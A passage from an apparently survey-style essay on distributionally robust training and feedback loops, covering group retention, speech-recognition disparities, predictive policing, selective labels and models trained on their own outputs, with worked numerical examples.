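Standard DRO can also bring only a small benefit. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.7% on CivilComments for DRO and 56.8% for average-loss training, with overall accuracies of 70.6% and 70.1%. The ensemble method it proposes did two points better than DRO on the worst group. In another test, which gradually increased the difference between training and test data, DRO was one point less accurate than average-loss training when there was no difference and 2.8 points more accurate when the difference was largest. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the population is likely to change, and repeated retraining can itself change the population.

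Researchers now often sort methods by the group information they need. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) distinguishes methods that need group labels for training, such as group DRO, from those that need them only in the validation set and those that need none. *ProME* (2026) makes a similar division when comparing its own method, which trains without group labels, with earlier ones. The distinction matters because a method described as working without group labels may still use them to choose its settings, as many methods in these comparisons do.

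Estimating the groups can work almost as well as knowing them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large models already trained on many tables of data. Across five datasets, its method had a mean worst-group accuracy of 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with the true ones. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.8%. For a speech company that does not record its users' accents, these results are more encouraging than those for uncertainty balls, although the benchmarks do not include accents.

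Yang and colleagues found that pretraining image models on larger and more varied datasets raised worst-group accuracy. But *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) concludes that scale alone is not enough for models that combine images and text. It tests these models on CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composed images in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead the classifier.

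Current models of this kind can also be improved considerably. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains models to stop relying on misleading cues. On a benchmark of such cues, this raised accuracy from 73.8% to 88.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 59.7% to 78.3% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much the worst-served group gained. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) penalises reliance on such cues in a model's internal representation of the data. Methods like these don't depend on reweighting alone, so the results about memorising models need not apply to them.

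A gain on one fixed dataset can also disappear when the makeup of the minority group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested existing methods under such changes. Most lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one that had done well on CelebA fell by about 35%. The same could happen between rounds of retraining. If the worst-served members of a group leave first, those who stay are easier to serve, and a model trained on them may fail the people who left.

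### Errors that look like a badly served group

Some of the high-loss examples that an uncertainty ball emphasises may simply be errors in the data.

Suppose 88 people in group A have the value 0, 10 people in group B have the value 1, and two further records wrongly give members of group A the value 10. The same prediction θ must be used for everyone, and the loss is squared error. The table gives the losses for people with correct records.

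| Training method | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Ball with r = 81 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 16.00 |
| Group DRO | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ball with r = 81, errors removed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ball is wide enough to put half the weight on the two errors, so the model moves halfway towards them and fits everyone poorly. Using group labels reduces the harm, but group DRO still gives group B a higher loss than average-loss training does, because the errors raise group A's measured loss so much that A appears to be the worse-served group.

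*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found the same sensitivity in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Both of the DRO methods tested did worse than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that had the highest loss under average-loss training, and the DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training got only slightly worse, but the DRO methods got much worse.

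The remedy, also called DORO, drops the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses at each step and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent for the chi-square ball.

| | Average-loss training | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 and 68.8 | 67.9 and 67.3 | 69.6 and 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 and 53.9 | 83.9 and 67.8 | 82.2 and 68.3 |
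| CivilComments | 92.0 and 64.6 | 90.1 and 65.6 | 90.1 and 67.2 |

On CelebA, training over the ball raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 11, a much larger drop than group DRO caused on its version of the same data. The results also depended on a validation set with group labels, and Zhai and colleagues could not find a satisfactory way to choose models without one.

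On CelebA, both DORO methods did best with a much smaller ball than the theory recommends. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so guaranteeing its protection would take a radius of about 15,000, as Hashimoto and colleagues measure it. The best radius was 9, which is what the theory would recommend if the smallest group made up 25% of the data.

Ignoring the hardest examples risks discarding a small group. In the invented example, a filter that drops 2% of the data would remove the two errors and give θ = 0.5. But if the data contained no errors and group B made up only 2% of it, the same filter could remove group B. A group that shrinks over rounds of retraining could therefore lose its protection once its share fell to ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) says that the DORO algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail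 even to estimate a mean from contaminated data.

### When the records put people in the wrong group

Group DRO avoids some of these problems, but only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to. A company might guess its users' accents from their postcodes, or rely on survey answers that people had reason to falsify.

Suppose group B has 100 members, but the records wrongly list 20 of them in group A and 20 members of A in group B. A classifier is right for 70 of the 80 members of B who are recorded correctly, for none of the 20 recorded as A, and for all 20 members of A recorded as B. Its accuracy is 90% for the recorded group B but 70% for the real group.

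In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove that if the records give a group its correct size but misplace a fraction γ of its members, the group's true rate of correct or incorrect decisions can differ from its recorded rate by at most γ. Their result concerns fairness constraints on these rates, but the same arithmetic applies to the group error rates that group DRO might use.

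The experiments used the Adult data and data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, with between 10% and 50% of people's groups deliberately misrecorded. When the groups were correct, the fairness constraints barely raised the error rate. On Adult, it was 14.59% with the constraints and 14.47% without them. As more groups were misrecorded, a classifier that met the constraints for the recorded groups increasingly violated them for the real groups.

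The first of the two remedies uses robust optimisation for a different purpose, requiring the constraints to hold for every population within a distance γ of each recorded group. This includes the real group if γ is large enough. The second estimates each person's chance of belonging to each group, using a small dataset that has both the recorded and the true labels. On average, both met the constraints for the real groups at every noise level, but made more mistakes overall than the classifier that treated the recorded groups as correct. The second remedy generally made fewer mistakes than the first because it used more information about the errors in the records.

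In supplementary experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO could still achieve high worst-group accuracy when the groups were somewhat misspecified. But a small error rate can matter more over repeated retraining if one group shrinks. Suppose the records misplace 2% of each group, and group A has 9,000 users and group B has 1,000. The recorded group B then has 1,160 people, 84% of whom belong there. If group B shrinks to 100 users while A stays the same size, the recorded group B has 278 people and only 35% of them belong there, so group DRO would be protecting a group made up mostly of members of A.

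## Whether people leave because of a model's errors

Robust training can lower a group's loss, but this keeps the group only if its members leave because of that loss. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that only loss affects retention. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019) allow for other reasons for leaving, such as a rejected loan application, and ask which fairness rules then keep both groups.

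### When a gap in shares keeps growing

Each group's users in the next round are again the current users who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers, b. In every round the developer minimises average loss but must follow a fairness rule, and may set a different threshold for each group. A group's retention rate, π, can depend on any feature of the decisions.

The main theorem assumes a monotonicity condition, which means that an increase in one group's share always leads to decisions that raise that group's retention and lower the other's. Suppose each group's initial share equals its share of newcomers, both groups are growing, and group A has the higher retention in the first round. Then A's share rises and the gap between the retention rates widens in every round. If the retention rates are equal at the start, the shares never change.

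The condition holds when people leave because of the same loss that the developer minimises, as long as a change in the shares changes the losses. Suppose A's share rises and the developer switches to a new model. The new model can't be worse for both groups, or the developer would have kept the old one, and it can't be better for both, or the developer would already have chosen it. So it helps one group and harms the other. It helps A, because the only change is that A counts for more.

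Zhang and colleagues prove that three common fairness rules do not stop this process when errors drive people away. The rules are a shared threshold for both groups, statistical parity (equal acceptance rates) and equal opportunity. Equal opportunity usually means that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of acceptance, but here it means that unqualified people do. The proof covers classifiers that apply a threshold to a single score, and assumes that the scores of qualified and unqualified people are well enough separated. The shares then converge to

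α(A)/α(B) = b(A)/b(B) × (1 − π(B))/(1 − π(A)).

The formula holds because a group with constant retention settles at b/(1 − π) members. The first factor compares how many people arrive, and the second compares how quickly they leave.

For example, suppose a classifier uses one threshold θ for everyone, and its error rates are

- 0.032 + 0.2 × θ² for group A
- 0.032 + 0.2 × (1 − θ)² for group B.

Equal numbers of newcomers join each group, and retention is 1 minus the error rate. The threshold with the lowest average error equals B's share of users. With equal shares it is 0.5, and both groups have an error rate of 8.2%. But this fixed point is unstable, because a small gap between the groups grows by about 1.8% a round. If the gap favours A, it stops growing when the threshold reaches 0.2. The error rate is then 4% for A and 16% for B, so the formula gives a ratio of A's users to B's of 0.16/0.04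 = 4. B has 20% of the users, so the threshold stays at 0.2.

Group DRO would keep the threshold at 0.5 and the shares equal. Its average error over an equal original population would also be lower, at 8.2% instead of 10%.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a disadvantaged group may eventually disappear. Under their formula, however, a group with a steady supply of newcomers keeps some share of the users unless the other group's retention reaches 1, as it does in the ±1 example.

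The group whose share of users shrinks need not be the smaller one. In their simulations, one group's qualified and unqualified members were harder to tell apart, so it had more errors. Under the three rules above, it ended up with a small share of users, sometimes even when it had more newcomers than the other group. Only a rule that equalised the groups' losses kept their shares in proportion to their numbers of newcomers. In a further test, where errors also discouraged newcomers, the gap grew more when the developer had to learn from the remaining users, because the shrinking group supplied too few examples. The researchers also trained classifiers on the Adult income data, but again simulated the departures.

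### Matching the rule to the reason for leaving

Equal losses worked in those simulations because losses determined who left. Zhang and colleagues' central finding is that a fairness rule sustains both groups only if it equalises whatever makes people leave.

Suppose 60 of every 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 30 of every 100 in group B. One rule accepts 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. Another accepts 46 of every 100 applicants in each group. In group A, it accepts 45 who would repay and 1 who would not. In group B, it accepts 29 who would repay and 17 who would not. For the table, suppose also that equal numbers of newcomers join each group, and that people leave at a rate proportional to their group's rate of errors or rejections.

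| | Equal error rates | Equal acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of A and B | 10% and 10% | 16% and 18% |
| Rejection rates of A and B | 42% and 66% | 54% and 54% |
| Final shares if errors drive people away | 50% and 50% | 53% and 47% |
| Final shares if rejections drive people away | 61% and 39% | 50% and 50% |

The first rule also satisfies equal opportunity in both senses, but the shares do not stay equal if people leave because of rejections. A lender using group DRO would choose the first rule, because its highest error rate is 10% rather than 18%. The lender could therefore treat both groups equally well by its own measure and still lose members of B faster.

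Group DRO would at least keep the gap from reinforcing itself, whatever makes people leave, because its model doesn't depend on the groups' shares. The ratio then settles at the value in the formula. An uncertainty ball offers less assurance, because the argument that it keeps every group above a minimum share assumes that low loss means high retention. A group whose members leave for another reason could shrink until the ball no longer protects it.

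The assumption that people leave because of a model's errors fits speech recognition better than lending. A speaker can decide whether a recogniser is good enough to keep using, but a rejected applicant cannot remain a borrower even if they want to. Under the first rule, 4 of the 58 borrowers accepted from group A default (7%), compared with 7 of the 34 from group B (21%). The lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, and if it measures loss by their defaults alone, B looks like the badly served group. A robust lender could reduce this loss by rejecting more people from B, which would drive the group away faster.

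Several reasons can also act together, as in one lending example from Zhang and colleagues where acceptance affects who stays and errors affect who applies. (The printed formula makes retention fall as acceptance rises, which contradicts the paper's own description.) A group's size depends on its arrival rate divided by its departure rate, so the lender has to equalise that ratio across groups. If errors put off a fifth of B's potential applicants and none of A's, B's members would have to leave at 80% of the rate of A's.

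The researchers propose a general method for such cases. The developer finds the decisions that lead to a stable population, then picks the ones that bring the groups' final ratio closest to the ratio of their newcomers. To do this, the developer has to know how people respond to the model. The method also optimizes only the long-run ratio, and in simulations the shares still moved apart in the early rounds. When qualified and unqualified people each responded to the errors made about their own kind, none of the four standard rules in the study kept the shares in proportion.

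Even when people leave because of a model's errors, robust training does not equalise departures if one group is harder to predict. An equal-loss rule could then keep the groups' shares in proportion, but only by making the model worse for the better-served group, which drives some of its members away. Proportionate shares are therefore not enough to make an end state fair.

### Evidence that errors make people leave

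The gap in errors is well measured. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 recordings from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the recording's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recordings with more features of African American Vernacular English tended to have more errors. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

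These figures don't determine how many people would leave, so the table applies the final-ratio formula to them under three invented retention functions, again with equal numbers of newcomers.

| What determines the departure rate | Final ratio, white to Black users | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 1.8 | 65% and 35% |
| Rate of unusable transcripts | 14.4 | 93% and 7% |
| 10% for unrelated reasons, plus a tenth of the word error rate | 1.1 | 53% and 47% |

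If people tolerate scattered mistakes but give up after complete failures, the gap in shares could be far larger than the gap in average errors. If most people leave for unrelated reasons, even nearly twice as many errors would have little effect, and robust training would prevent few departures. Determining which case holds requires data on what people do after errors.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. Errors frustrated 77% of them, and 93% said they changed how they spoke in order to be understood. But the study could not measure whether errors make people leave, because it excluded anyone who had already stopped using the technology because of them. Participants had to use voice technology at least a few times a month,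 have experienced errors and attribute those errors to the way they spoke.

The survey by Liang and Wassink has a similar limitation, because all 215 participants reported using voice technology regularly. Some of the 49.8% who said they stop using the technology may have meant that they give up on one request or one device. The share who said they stop was 80.0% in Tucson, 55.8% in Miami Beach, 47.7% in Atlanta and 36.1% on the Gulf Coast. Participants in Tucson, who were mostly Native American, also reported the most difficulties, which fits the idea that errors drive people away. But Gulf Coast participants were more likely than Atlanta participants to report each of the four listed difficulties, and less likely to say they stop. This comparison is rough because the Atlanta questionnaire offered different options. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers.

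Liang and Wassink also cite a 2022 study by Pospisil and colleagues, in which about 76% of people who found the effort and concerns of using voice assistants excessive said they would never return. That is closer to a permanent departure, but "concerns" can include more than errors. *StepWrite* (2025), a study of tools for writing by voice, provides more direct evidence. Several non-native speakers gave up on Microsoft Word's voice commands after frequent misfires, even though they had printed instructions. But they gave up on one feature during a test, and the study does not show whether they would have stopped using a product in daily life.

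People also avoid voice technology for reasons other than errors. In an American survey by Pew Research Center (2017), 61% of people who did not use voice assistants said they were not interested. The figure is old, and it covers people who had never tried an assistant as well as those who had stopped.

Someone who leaves one speech recogniser may move to another. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* reports 2022 tests in which the word error rate for African American speakers was 26% with Google and 9% with Amazon. The tests used only four speakers from each group, reading from word lists. But if such differences persist in ordinary use, a company could lose users from a group because a competitor serves them better, even while its error rate for that group is falling.

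None of these studies followed the same groups through several rounds of retraining, and Hashimoto and colleagues only simulated the rounds in their autocomplete study. A stronger test would randomly assign members of each group to recognisers with different error rates and record who was still using them months later. Researchers could then estimate the slope of the retention function, which determines whether a small gap grows or closes, and check whether the groups respond to errors in the same way, as Hashimoto and colleagues assume.

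### People who adapt instead of leaving

There is stronger evidence that people change their behaviour. In the survey by Liang and Wassink, 82.8% of participants said they repeated themselves after a failure. At the three sites that offered more detailed options, 71.3% said they slowed down, 59.7% changed their wording and 69.0% completed the task by hand. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. *Interacting with Alexa (2026)*, a long-term study of one user with Down syndrome, reports that the user found "Alessa" worked as a wake word and replaced some difficult commands with familiar words, although other commands remained a problem.

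People who adapt to a model's errors stay in the data, but their adaptation changes what the data contain. Suppose a recogniser gets 35% of a group's words wrong when they speak naturally and 20% wrong when they adjust their speech. If they adjust it for four-fifths of their words, the measured error rate is 23%. If another group's error rate is 19%, the measured gap is 4 points, but the gap for natural speech is 16. Robust training responds only to the measured gap. It also has few examples of the group's natural speech to learn from, so the next model may again work best for people who adjust. Retraining could settle at a fixed point where nobody leaves and the loss gap looks small, but one group has to do extra work to be understood.

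When people repeat failed requests, they produce more recordings, which can offset the loss of users who leave. If a speech recogniser fails on 30% of one group's requests and 10% of another's, and everyone repeats each request until it succeeds, every 100 requests produce about 143 recordings from the first group and 111 from the second. The first group could therefore lose more than a fifth of its users before its share of the recordings fell below what it would have been without repetition. The extra recordings help only if the developer can find out what the speakers meant. People who complete the task by hand instead can remain users while contributing less speech.

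Zhang and colleagues show that adaptation can make the gap between groups grow faster. In one version of their model, people improve their scores when the decisions increasingly disfavour them. As qualified people move further above the threshold, fewer remain just above it, so raising the threshold again causes fewer errors. If the larger group benefits from a higher threshold, the developer raises it further and the other group's loss increases. This result holds only if scores change slowly compared with the groups' shares and the threshold.

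Developers can also collect the missing speech directly. In the same survey, 75.5% of respondents were willing to contribute voice samples, though some wanted payment. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a classifier to find recordings in African American English and trained a recogniser further on data selected this way. The recogniser's word error rate on that dialect fell by a relative 7.7%, and the relative disparity with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. Such a classifier might miss people who hide their dialect from the recogniser, so samples of natural speech would still be useful.

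### People who cannot leave

Some people have no choice about using a model. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) warns that voice-based hiring tools may reject or misinterpret people with atypical speech, and an applicant may have no other way to apply. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients in home healthcare. A home healthcare patient is unlikely to choose the software that transcribes the visit.

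If nobody can leave because of errors, the model does not affect the groups' shares, so average-loss retraining cannot drive a small group away. But it can still serve that group badly in every round, as it would in the 90/10 toy model from the first section. The case for robust training then depends on how much priority the worst-served people should have.

The groups may also differ in how easily they can leave. Suppose group A can switch to typing and loses 10% of its members each round, while group B depends on voice control and loses only 2%. With equal numbers of newcomers, B ends up five times as large as A, even if the recogniser makes more mistakes with B's speech. Average-loss retraining would then give B more weight, which is the opposite of disparity amplification. A developer who measured quality by retention would wrongly conclude that the recogniser served B better.

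## Whether the result holds when models train on data they helped to create

A model can distort its own training data even if no users leave. Its decisions may determine which outcomes get recorded, as when police find crime only where a model sends them. Its outputs may also enter the next training set, as when people post text that a language model wrote. When users leave, a robust objective can protect a small group by giving more weight to the members who remain. In the first two cases, the group's records may be missing or wrong, and extra weight does not fix either problem.

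### When police find crime only where they look

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a police department that sends an officer to one of two areas each day. The chance of choosing an area equals its share of the recorded crimes. The department records any crime the officer finds, while crime in the other area goes unrecorded. The department aims to divide visits in proportion to crime.

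Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. To keep the run short, suppose also that the department makes 1,000 visits a month and divides them between the two areas using only the previous month's records. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
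| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The correct split is 476 visits to A and 524 to B every month. But from the second month, B gets more visits because of its higher crime rate, and each visit there also produces more crime records, so the ratio of B's records to A's grows by 10% a month.

Ensign and colleagues keep all past records in their basic model, and prove that the area with more crime eventually gets all the visits, however small the difference. If the crime rates are equal, the visits settle at a random split that depends on the initial records. With one initial record in each area, every split is equally likely. These results describe only the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and each area starts with 100 records,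 B has only twice as many records as A by the time A has 100,000. A short memory, as in the table, makes the drift much faster.

The researchers also simulated policing in Oakland, California. When the busiest area was paired with the second busiest, it should have received 56.7% of the visits but ended up with all of them. Crimes that residents report reduce the error, because they do not depend on where the police go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busiest area about 60%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably.

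The proposed remedy weights each discovered crime in inverse proportion to how often police visit the area. In month 21 of the table, police found 13 crimes in 129 visits to one area and 96 in 871 visits to the other. These rates are about 10% and 11%, so the next month's visits would return to 476 and 524. In the simulations, the weighting brought visits close to the correct shares. It also worked for PredPol, a commercial policing system, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

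Robust training would use different weights. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the share of visits that goes to A, fitted with squared loss to records that count as 1 for A and 0 for B. Average-loss training sets θ to A's share of the records, which produces the figures in the table. Group DRO, with the two areas as its groups, sets θ to 0.5 every month. This stops the runaway feedback, but only because the model no longer responds to crime. If visits uncovered crime 5% of the time in A and 20% in B, A should get 20% of the visits, but group DRO would still give it half.

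Even the correct weights fail when visits become rare. With eight visits to A in month 51, there is a 43% chance that the police find no crime there. Zero records multiplied by any weight is still zero, so A would then get no visits in any later month.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Lenders also lack outcomes for the applicants they reject. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) study this problem in a real system for detecting fraud in account applications, and warn that it can harm both accuracy and fairness.

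*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an extreme example, in which every applicant would repay. Group A makes up 10% of applicants and group B 90%. The lender's score is θ for members of A and −θ for members of B, where θ cannot be negative, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0. If θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only group A. These borrowers all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model predicts that members of B have a 5% chance of repaying, but its loss on the recorded outcomes, which all come from group A, is only 0.05. If the lender could train on everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0, and it would accept everyone.

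An uncertainty ball makes no difference here, because the records contain only members of A who repaid. Every reweighting of these records gives the same average loss, so the robust model also has θ = 3.

The balls that Hashimoto and colleagues use contain only reweightings of the observed data, so a group with no records has zero weight in every distribution, however wide the ball is. Reweighting within a ball with r = 81 can raise a group with 1% of the data to about 91% of the total weight, a group with 0.1% to 29%, and a group with 0.01% to 9%. Group DRO also fails for a group with no records, because there is no average loss to minimise. When users leave, a steady supply of newcomers usually keeps a group's share above zero. But a lender with a fixed cut-off may never record an outcome for anyone below it.

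A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with people unlike any in the data, but the lender still does not know what outcomes to expect for them. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) shows that the ball must often be extremely large to contain the true distribution. It then includes so many other distributions that a robust learner cannot predict anything with confidence. The paper uses examples without outcomes to reduce the set of distributions the learner must consider.

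Another approach uses each person's chance of being selected. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) builds these probabilities into a robust method for hiring, admissions and lending. For example, a lender could count an accepted applicant ten times if they had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance. A fixed cut-off is again a problem, because people below it had no chance of acceptance and so don't appear in the records. Such corrections commonly assume that the recorded features account for who was selected, an assumption that *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) discusses.

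*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* uses a different kind of robustness. The lender keeps rejected applicants in the training data and gives each a range of possible repayment probabilities. Training minimises an upper bound on the loss over that range. In the example, a lender with no information about group B would use a range from 0% to 100%. This reduces θ from 3 to about 0.11 and raises B's predicted chance of repaying from 5% to 47%. But B's score is still below 0, so the lender rejects the whole group. If the lender knew that at least one in nine members of B would repay, the middle of the range would rise enough to bring θ to 0, and the lender would accept everyone.

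The paper proves that one round of this method gives a model within a limited distance of the one that complete records would give. For a standard linear classifier, the limit is proportional to

average over all applicants of: (1 if rejected, 0 if accepted) × width of the range.

The limit therefore falls when the lender accepts more people or knows more about those it rejects. The proof does not guarantee that repeated rounds converge, but in the paper's lending simulation, repeated retraining with this method performed about as well as retraining with every outcome recorded.

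Missing outcomes can also make it impossible to calculate how badly a model serves the worst-served people. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that incomplete records are compatible with a range of values for tail risk, the average loss of the worst-served fraction of a population. Collecting more outcomes narrows the range, and the paper ranks the outcomes to collect by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

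So reweighting does not remove the cause of this loop, although it can sometimes stop the effect, as in the policing example. Allowing for unknown outcomes limits the damage. Removing the cause requires collecting the missing records, for example by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off.

### When a model's labels become training data

In the second loop, the records exist but a model produced some of them. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study when this makes a bias grow without limit. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k others. The next model trains on these and all earlier data.

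The paper gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. Two-thirds of the women are nurses. The most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses, so its labels make the next dataset more biased. A model that randomly chooses "nurse" two-thirds of the time leaves the proportion unchanged.

Let δ be a limit on how far the bias in a model's outputs can differ from the bias in its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, Taori and Hashimoto prove that

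total change in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m.

Suppose δ is one percentage point and the model labels 80% of new examples. In the worst case, the bias b in the data settles where b = 0.8 × (b + 1), so b is 4 points. The next model adds another point, which brings its own bias to 5 points. If the model labels only half of the new examples, its bias settles at 2 points at most. If it labels all of them, its bias can grow without limit.

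The experiments partly match the theory. On a set of images, half of which show dogs, the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 points over 90 rounds when it labelled half of the new data, and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80%. Accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. Bias grew much more for photographs of activities that the data associate with women. About 70% of the people in these photographs were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels, and to 97% when it supplied 80%. For activities associated with men, the bias towards labelling people as men grew.

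For text, the outcome depended on how the model generated it. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, finish sentences for 13 rounds, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetition. When the model sampled from its likely next words, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the count rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical limit. Training the model five times as long made its outputs behave more like samples and reduced the final count to 0.8, but the longer training also made the model much worse at predicting new text.

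These tests used average-loss training. In the nurse example, group DRO with nurses and doctors as its groups would predict a 50% chance of each for every photograph. If the model then sampled its labels, it would label half of the women as nurses instead of two-thirds. This would stop the bias towards nurses from growing, but the share of women labelled as nurses would be 17 percentage points too low.

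A more serious problem is that robust training relies on the labels to identify the worst-served group. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of group A and 20% of group B, and it labels all of the next training set. An exact copy would match every label and have zero measured loss for both groups, so neither average-loss nor robust training would change it. If people labelled half of the data, the copy's measured error rates would be 2.5% and 10%. Group DRO could then respond to the gap, but the measured gap would be half the real one.

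Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found this kind of false reassurance when they trained sequences of image classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before. Each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when compared with its predecessor's labels, but when compared with the original labels, accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10–15% over 40 generations and gaps between groups widened. On FairFace, a set of face photographs, accuracy at predicting gender fell from an already poor 57% to chance within ten generations.

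The researchers also trained sequences of image generators, each on images produced by the previous one. On CelebA, the smaller group's share of the generated images eventually fell to zero, while on FairFace the groups stayed balanced even as the images deteriorated. They found it hard to predict which kinds of image would come to dominate.

Their remedy, STAR, tries to fill each training batch with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and label, drawing from a pool a quarter or a third larger than the batch. In the sequences of classifiers, this narrowed the gap in positive predictions on three of the four datasets. It did not make the FairFace classifiers fairer, because the original generator produced too few adequate images of people who were not white. Group DRO could give those few images more weight but could not add to them. Wyllie and colleagues decided against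 DRO because it might protect some other badly served group instead of the marginalised people they wanted to help.

### How much human data is enough

Hardt gives a more optimistic account of language models that train partly on their own text. Let λ be the fraction of each new training set that the current model wrote. With unlimited data and perfect training on average loss, the next model's predictions are

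next prediction = (1 − λ) × human pattern + λ × current prediction.

The distance from the human pattern is therefore multiplied by λ each round. With 10% human text, λ is 0.9, and the distance halves about every seven rounds. If the developer keeps all old data and adds new data in the same proportions, each halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. With no human text, the predictions never change in theory, but in practice they can get worse because each finite sample may omit rare cases.

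Hardt does not analyse fairness between groups, but the proof shows why reweighting groups would not help in this setting. The model can fit every context separately, so any weight above zero gives the same best prediction for that context. Giving ten times the weight to text in a minority dialect would leave the predictions for that dialect unchanged. They depend on the share of the dialect's text that people wrote. If that share is 20% for one dialect and 2% for another, about 1% of the initial distance remains after 20 rounds for the first and 67% for the second. To reduce the distance faster for the second dialect, the developer would have to collect more human text in it, or give human text more weight than model text within it.

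A real model cannot fit every context separately, so the groups' weights can still affect how it divides its errors among them. The theorem also requires every context to remain in the data. If a dialect disappears from the training text, the theorem no longer applies to it, and robust training has no examples of it to reweight.

Hardt also considers recommenders whose predictions influence what people watch. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and an echo of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its predicted watch time feeds back into its actual watch time. Another has a quality of 2 and an echo of 0.5. Average-loss retraining settles at quality/(1 − echo), which is 5 for the first video and 4 for the second, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of strength 1 on large predictions, the formula becomes quality/(2 − echo), which gives 0.83 and 1.33 and puts the better video first. If a platform's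 echo were stronger for one group of creators, this penalty could reduce their advantage, while reweighting the groups would have no effect.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model for five rounds on biographies that it had completed from the opening words of human-written ones. The difference in how it recognised the professions of men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 on their scale. The researchers argue that fairness deteriorates before ordinary measures of quality do, citing the model's improvement at predicting its training text. But that text changed every round and may have become more predictable. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%.

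When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, but by then its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the model made the deterioration less steady but did not prevent it. The study did not test a robust objective.

A robust objective therefore does not remove the cause of this loop when the labels themselves are wrong. It may slow the effect on a small group if the model has limited capacity and people still label or write enough of that group's data. There is better evidence for adding human data and for making the model's outputs match the proportions in its training data.

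### Repeated preference training

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the one they prefer. If most annotators belong to one group, average-loss training mainly follows that group's preferences. Developers can instead use a max-min objective, which is group DRO applied to preferences, to try to get the best result for the worst-served group.

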